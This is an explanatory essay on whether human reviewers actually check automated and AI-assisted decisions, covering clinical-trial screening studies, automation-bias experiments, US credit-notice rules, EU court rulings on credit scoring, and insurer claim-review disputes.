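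The trial's final analysis found no meaningful time saving. A shortage of charts probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers had planned the trial's size around measuring time. When the interim results came out in 2024, Mendel.ai had announced that its software made screening more accurate and quicker, as Clinical Trials Arena reported. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites the interim report and still says the trial showed that human-AI teams substantially reduced processing time.

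Parikh has declared that he holds stock in Mendel.ai, has consulted for the company and has received research funding from it, according to the American Society of Clinical Oncology. These ties are a reason for some caution about the accuracy gain, but they make the disappointing time result more believable.

At least two explanations could reconcile that result with the TrialGPT studies. Reading the chart may take up most of the time. If a coordinator spends 35 minutes reading and three minutes deciding, halving the decision time saves only a minute and a half. Alternatively, the coordinators may have saved time on some criteria and spent it checking others, which would explain why accuracy rose while the total time stayed the same. Neither explanation is certain, because the studies also used different software and very different records.

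### When faster review means less checking

A reviewer might spend six seconds on the lung-cancer patient, compare 52 with 60, and reject him. Another might spend the same six seconds reading "eligible" and move on without checking anything.

Overall accuracy doesn't always show whether a coordinator is checking a system's answers or simply accepting them. If the system is slightly more accurate than she is, she can become faster and more accurate by accepting every answer. But she will catch none of its errors, and she won't notice if an update makes it worse.

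The most direct remedy is to report accuracy separately for the cases where the system was wrong. Fang and colleagues already have the data to do this. The system mislabelled 99 pairs, and for each pair, one clinician gave a label with the system's help and another gave one without it. If the unassisted clinicians were right on 80 pairs and the assisted clinicians on only 60, the system's output would have misled clinicians about 20 times.

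The published totals don't show which group did better on the 99 pairs. The assisted clinicians made 54 errors in all, so they were right on at least 45 of the pairs. By the same reasoning, the unassisted clinicians were right on at least 47. The true numbers could be much higher.

Qian suggests measuring how often reviewers override the system and how often they check its output against the source documents. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own, because a low rate could mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive. Opening a source document doesn't prove that a reviewer read it carefully, but a reviewer who never opened it can't have caught an error visible only there.

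Comparing a reviewer's behaviour on the system's correct and incorrect answers would be more informative. If she is checking, she should spend longer on the incorrect ones and open more of the record, at least when something in the table looks odd. If she spends six seconds on an answer of either kind, she probably isn't noticing the difference.

### Planting errors

Real AI errors can be too rare to study, so some researchers introduce errors deliberately. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

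| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost almost 37 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this effect, because if a system were wrong in 2% of cases, the same loss on those cases would lower the radiologists' overall accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

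The effect was smaller in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another breast-imaging experiment. Radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of 150 assessments when the AI's risk estimate was correct, and in 67.3% of another 150 when it was deliberately wrong. Wrong estimates reduced accuracy most among residents early in their training, while advanced residents stayed about as accurate.

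The method would transfer well to eligibility decisions, although reading an image is different from checking a written criterion and a good matching system would make errors in fewer than 12 of 40 suggestions. Researchers could start with a correct table for the lung-cancer patient and change the clearance verdict from "not met" to "met", leaving "52 mL/min" beside it. In another patient's table, they could replace the current clearance with an outdated one, or remove a passage that mentions brain metastases. A reviewer can catch the changed verdict by reading the row, but she has to open the record to catch the outdated value or the missing passage. The errors she caught would therefore show how thoroughly she had checked.

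Using past records would be safer than using current patients, who could lose a place in a trial because of a planted error. The researchers would also have to keep the errors fairly rare, or reviewers would become suspicious and check more carefully than they do at work.

### No group saw only a score

None of the three timing studies had a group of reviewers who saw only a score. Jin and colleagues compared TrialGPT's output with no output, and Fang and colleagues compared the complete TrialGPT 2.0 report with no report. The oncology trial compared people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Fang and colleagues also cite a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2025, that compared manual screening with screening assisted by RECTIFIER, the system for screening heart-failure patients. That trial therefore measured the effect of assistance as a whole.

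The adapted TrialGPT that Syed and colleagues tested is probably the closest thing to a score in use, but they did not compare a group of screeners given the score with another given the reasons.

These studies therefore can't show that reasons save time or prevent errors. In the TrialGPT 2.0 experiment, for example, the clinicians may have worked faster because the explanations saved them from looking up criteria. Or they may have relied mainly on the category, slowing down only when "Highly Recommended" or "Low Fit" surprised them, in which case a score alone might have saved just as much time. The drop in wrongly accepted patients, from 14 to one, could also have come from either the explanations or the category.

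Fang and colleagues could easily have tested the effect of the explanations by hiding them for a third of the patients and showing only the category and fit score. Researchers could run a similar experiment with TrialMind, the paper-screening system, by showing some reviewers a paper's total score and others its marks for each criterion.

The number of errors matters more than the number of cases. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of wrong verdicts with a score and 60% with a table. Researchers would need about 95 wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the system is wrong one time in ten, that means about 950 cases per group, though planting errors could greatly reduce that number. Fang and colleagues' 900 pairs contained 99 errors, so adding a group of the same size that saw only the score would have been nearly enough, but the study would also have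 needed more than two clinicians. With so few, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the displays or the reviewers.

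## Reasons and human review in credit and insurance

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and a low score does not count as one. European courts have more recently ruled on what a company must explain when a computer scores someone. Most of these rules serve the rejected applicant rather than an employee who checks the system's work. The applicant can be a good checker, because she knows whether she changed jobs last year or owes the debt on her record. In insurance, by contrast, company doctors have signed refusals at high speed.

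### What a US lender must give as a reason

Congress added the duty to explain when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the purpose was to tell applicants the specific problem, such as a short time in the area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt, and not only that they fell short of a lender's standards.

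Regulation B implements this duty. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, contains the rule and its official commentary. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The regulation explicitly rules out answering that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

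The law also requires the reasons to be the factors the lender actually used. The official sample notice has a checklist of common reasons, but a lender can't just tick the nearest one. Appendix C to the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks. It should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant with excellent references from finance companies would probably think the broader reason was a mistake.

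The standard is low in other respects. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The equivalent in the lung-cancer table would be a row with "creatinine clearance" in the first column and the rest left blank. The patient would know which test to ask about, but not that his result was 52 or that the trial required 60.

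The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to supply some of what is missing. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), a lender that uses a credit score to refuse an applicant must disclose the score, its date and source, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). The lender must also tell the applicant about her rights to a free credit report and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. The report is the closest equivalent to a supporting passage available to the applicant. If the lender gives "delinquent credit obligations" as its reason, she can look up the debt and see whether it is hers.

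These disclosures don't replace the lender's specific reasons. The key factors explain the credit agency's score, but the lender may refuse an applicant for something else, such as her income. Federal Reserve examination procedures require the notice to state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

### Getting reasons out of a score

A simple credit-scoring model gives points for each factor and adds them up. No single factor decides the result, so the lender needs a method for choosing which to report. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

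In this invented example, the minimum passing score is 100 and the applicant has 85.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the minimum | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 32 | 2 | 45 | **15** |
| Debt compared with income | 12 | 24 | **12** | 26 | **14** |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | **10** | 18 | 8 |
| Time at current address | 18 | 14 | none | 16 | none |
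| Existing account with the lender | 15 | 12 | none | 15 | none |
| Total | 85 | 102 | | 120 | |

For the same applicant, model and score, a lender that reports the two largest shortfalls would cite debt and time in the job under the first method, but payment history and debt under the second. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results. A machine-learning model may not assign points to each factor. The lender must then estimate how much each factor contributed, and different estimation methods can give different results.

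Neither list tells the applicant what would have changed the decision. If she reduced her debts enough to earn the near-minimum average of 24 points, she would score 97 and the lender would still refuse her. Raising her payment history to the average for all applicants would give her 100, just enough to pass, although the first method ranks it as the smallest of her three shortfalls. She might also gain the 15 points she needs on factors where she already does well.

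A clearance of 52 fails a written minimum of 60 whatever the results on the other criteria, and anyone with the laboratory report can confirm it. A loan applicant, by contrast, can check only the facts that went into her score. She can prove that the lender recorded the wrong start date for her job, but no fact about her can show that eight months in a job deserves ten points rather than fifteen. Under the commentary, the lender must disclose the age of her car if it was a principal reason, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

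Credit also has some written criteria. A lender may automatically refuse anyone who is a minor or has declared bankruptcy, but it must disclose that specific factor. An adult refused as a minor needs only a birth certificate to show the mistake. Such a reason is much closer to a row in a trial-screening table than "length of residence" is.

Some lenders combine a score with human judgement. In one arrangement the commentary describes, the lender uses the score to decide clear cases and has an employee assess those in a "gray band" between approval and refusal, which is a form of routing. If the score alone led to a refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score, but if the employee refused the loan, they must come from both the score and the employee's assessment. A lender therefore has to know which stage produced each refusal. Recording this would also be useful to a hospital,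 since it would show how often the human stage changed anything.

### When the application is incomplete

Regulation B also lets a lender respond to an application that lacks something the applicant could supply by sending her a notice that specifies what it needs and gives her a reasonable time to respond. The lender may refuse the application as incomplete only if it doesn't have enough information to decide. Otherwise, it must decide on the information it has and can't give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusing.

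Trial screening has no equivalent of these credit rules, but the distinction would be useful there. If the lung-cancer patient's clearance is 52, his record already contains enough to reject him, so "no brain scan" would be the wrong reason to give. If his clearance is 72, the scan could decide the case, and the coordinator should ask him about it. He may have had one at another hospital last month, and she might not find that out even after searching his record for an hour.

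### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their models are too complicated for them to understand. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample refusal forms.

Neither is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew together while it reviewed its guidance. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the CFPB said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

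The underlying duty to explain a refusal remains, because it comes from the statute, the regulation and the official commentary. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes, and none of them removes this duty. The copy of Appendix C on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, still contains the warning against ticking the nearest reason.

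A lender that uses a neural network must therefore give applicants the same kind of reasons as one that uses a points table. Applicants no longer have an explicit statement from the agency that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving those reasons. A lender might now argue that the question is open, though the regulation's wording offers little support for this argument.

### When producing a score is itself a decision

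Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. In SCHUFA (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a company can avoid this rule by having a computer produce only a score and leaving the decision to somebody else.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries she believed were wrong. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) recounts that SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. SCHUFA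 added that its customers made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The CJEU found that all three conditions held. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the processing was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When the recipient of a score "draws strongly" on it in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

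The CJEU also pointed out that, otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This would leave the applicant with nobody to ask. Coordinators at a hospital that buys a matching tool which returns only "0.82" could be in much the same position as the bank, with no reasons to pass on.

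Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The ruling means that a company can't make a score count as a human decision merely by having an employee act on it. But the CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and no test for whether a reviewer is actually checking. The judgment is based mainly on the score's effect on the applicant, which is the same whether or not the bank's staff open her file.

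### What explanation the person is owed

The later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that her credit score was good, so she had reason to suspect something was wrong.

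An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least an adequate reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the CJEU what the company had to provide, and the CJEU answered in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either to challenge the result. The CJEU tied the right to an explanation to the person's ability to give her point of view and contest the decision. *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a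 summary by the German lawyer Helbing, adds that she should be able to verify whether the data are accurate and whether the company processed them lawfully.

One useful way to explain a decision is to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. The legal commentary presents this as a requirement, but the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states only that it "could in particular be appropriate". A company may therefore be able to satisfy the rule in another way.

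For the loan applicant with 85 points, such an explanation might read, "If you had missed no payments in the past two years and everything else had stayed the same, we would have accepted you." That is more informative than "payment history", which is all that US law requires the lender to write, and someone could test it by changing the record and running the model again. In the lung-cancer table, "clearance 52, minimum 60" already gives the same kind of information.

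Trade secrets don't give the company a complete defence. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude the person's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. This could add a third kind of checker, an official who can see how the model works when the applicant can't, but only after somebody has complained.

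A person who complains may have to persist for years, longer than a patient who needs a place in a cancer trial can wait. OQ filed her complaint in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. In CK's case, the CJEU took three years to answer the Austrian court's questions.

### Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per refusal

Health insurers decide whether a treatment meets the written terms of a policy, and many use software to pick out claims for refusal. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PxDx, a system used by the US insurer Cigna. PxDx checks the code for a test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it justified. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign off refusals in batches.

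The reporters calculated from internal records that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed the refusals without opening patients' files.

Cigna disputed the account. It said PxDx was a simple tool for paying routine, low-cost claims faster, not artificial intelligence, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. A patient could still receive the bill. Journalists drew the figures from company documents, and no court established them.

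The reason PxDx gave was a mismatch between two codes rather than an unexplained score, and a doctor could confirm the mismatch almost at once. But she could not determine in 1.2 seconds whether the patient needed the test, because that depended on symptoms and history recorded elsewhere. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor and one of the patients in the investigation, contested Cigna's refusal to pay for a vitamin D test, and an independent reviewer eventually decided in his favour.

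The equivalent in the lung-cancer example would be a coordinator who reads "no brain scan code found" in the table and rejects the patient without looking for a scan report. The row would be accurate, brief and easy to check, but the decision could still be wrong. A clear reason for each criterion therefore doesn't guarantee a real review, at least when reviewers can approve dozens of decisions with a few clicks.

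### The nH Predict lawsuit

The dispute over nH Predict concerns its estimates of how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility or similar setting after leaving hospital. The tool bases these estimates on patients with similar characteristics. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth later acquired.

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth in Minnesota, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the insurer used predictions from an AI tool to end payment for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the predictions are a guide for planning care and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

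In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge did not find that the tool had decided anyone's care.

The most widely repeated number from the complaint, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the rest is likely to be lower. The appeals don't show how much lower, or which mistakes came from the tool and which from the employees who used it.

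### Medicare's rules on individual assessment

Some of the insurers in these disputes run Medicare Advantage plans, the privately managed version of the US public insurance programme for older people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the programme, requires these plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and doctors' recommendations. Before a plan issues a refusal on medical grounds, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review it.

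CMS applied the rule to algorithms in guidance it sent to insurers in February 2024. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it can't end the care based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's actual condition rather than decide the case from a group average.

A separate CMS rule from January 2024 covers prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments. From 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer must give the provider a specific reason when they refuse a request for a medical service. The reason goes to a doctor or her staff, who know the patient's case and can send whatever is missing. The doctor is perhaps the person best placed to check the refusal, because she understands both the record and the criterion. But she may also have a financial interest in the treatment,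 so her objections need checking too.

CMS has since extended prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had used it sparingly. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, announced in June 2025, is due to run for six years from January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. If a company finds that a request does not meet Medicare's requirements, a licensed clinician must make the decision.

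The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician who overturns a wrong refusal therefore reduces her employer's income, at least in the short term, though CMS also planned to adjust payments for quality. Regulators can require a clinician's signature on each refusal, but the signature doesn't show how long she spent reviewing the case. WISeR would be more informative if CMS published the time spent per refusal, the share of the system's proposed refusals that clinicians overturned, and the results of an independent check on a random sample.

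### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals directly with the internal reviewer. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), pricing life and health insurance, and deciding eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

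Awareness that computers can mislead people is a modest goal. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues might well have had that awareness, and most of them still followed the false suggestions. Article 14 also does not specify a form of output. A developer could try to meet it with a table, a score with documented error rates, or both, and the article does not require evidence that reviewers catch more errors with the chosen display.

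Article 86 gives a person the right to request an explanation when an organisation uses the output of one of these high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. She must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so in many credit cases people will probably rely mainly on the GDPR.

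The oversight duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring.

### The person refused as a checker

An applicant and an internal reviewer need different things from an explanation. The reviewer knows the criteria or can look them up, but has to find the facts in the applicant's record. The applicant knows most of the facts but may never have seen the criteria. An explanation such as "Time in current job: 8 months, minimum 12" would let both of them find a mistake. "Time in current job" alone helps mainly the applicant, and only if she guesses what the lender got wrong.

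Applicants and reviewers also have different incentives. An applicant has only one case and a strong reason to read it closely. Unlike some participants in the fact-checking experiments, she will not accept a wrong refusal merely because it sounds plausible. A reviewer with a quota may have forty cases to finish that day, and she is unlikely to see a refusal again after wrongly approving it.

But applicants notice only the errors that count against them. A borrower approved by mistake has no reason to complain, and a patient wrongly admitted to a trial may not know that his kidneys make the drug dangerous. Applicants also can't check everything in their own records. They can confirm where they work, but the lung-cancer patient probably doesn't know his creatinine clearance.

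Few people contest a refusal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 people and 5% of them appeal, 95 errors remain even if every appeal succeeds. An internal reviewer who caught only 40% of the errors would leave 60. People who are wrongly refused are probably more likely to appeal than others, but 40% of them would have to appeal successfully to correct as many errors as that reviewer.

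In trial screening, the patient often has no chance to check the decision. If the system marks him ineligible and the coordinator agrees, he may never learn that the trial existed. A hospital could send patients or their doctors a short list of the criteria the patient appeared to fail and the facts behind each one, as a lender does, but with the values and thresholds included. This would take some care, because a frightened patient may read too much hope into "you failed only one criterion."

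### What these cases can't show about cause

Regulation B shows that large organisations can routinely give reasons for individual refusals. It does not show that applicants who receive reasons find more errors than those who receive only a score. The notices are compulsory, so there is no comparable group of American applicants who go without them. A comparison with another country would also reflect differences in credit reports, courts and lending practices.

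Another weakness of the insurance cases is that reporters and lawyers look for decisions that went badly. Van Terheyden's case shows that a company doctor can approve a wrong refusal, but not how often this happens. The 1.2-second average doesn't give an error rate either, because some mismatched codes may have been obvious mistakes by the clinic, and a doctor who spent ten minutes on each would have refused them too.

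The figure also doesn't show why the doctors were so quick. They may have trusted the software or had too many claims to review. The batch screen may have made it easy to approve fifty refusals together, or the doctors may have believed that a mismatch was enough to justify refusal. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and only some involve changing what the doctor sees. To test whether the display matters, an insurer could show some doctors only the code mismatch and others the mismatch with the relevant lines from the patient's file, while keeping the workload and approval screen the same. Independent doctors could then re-examine a random sample of the refusals from each group.
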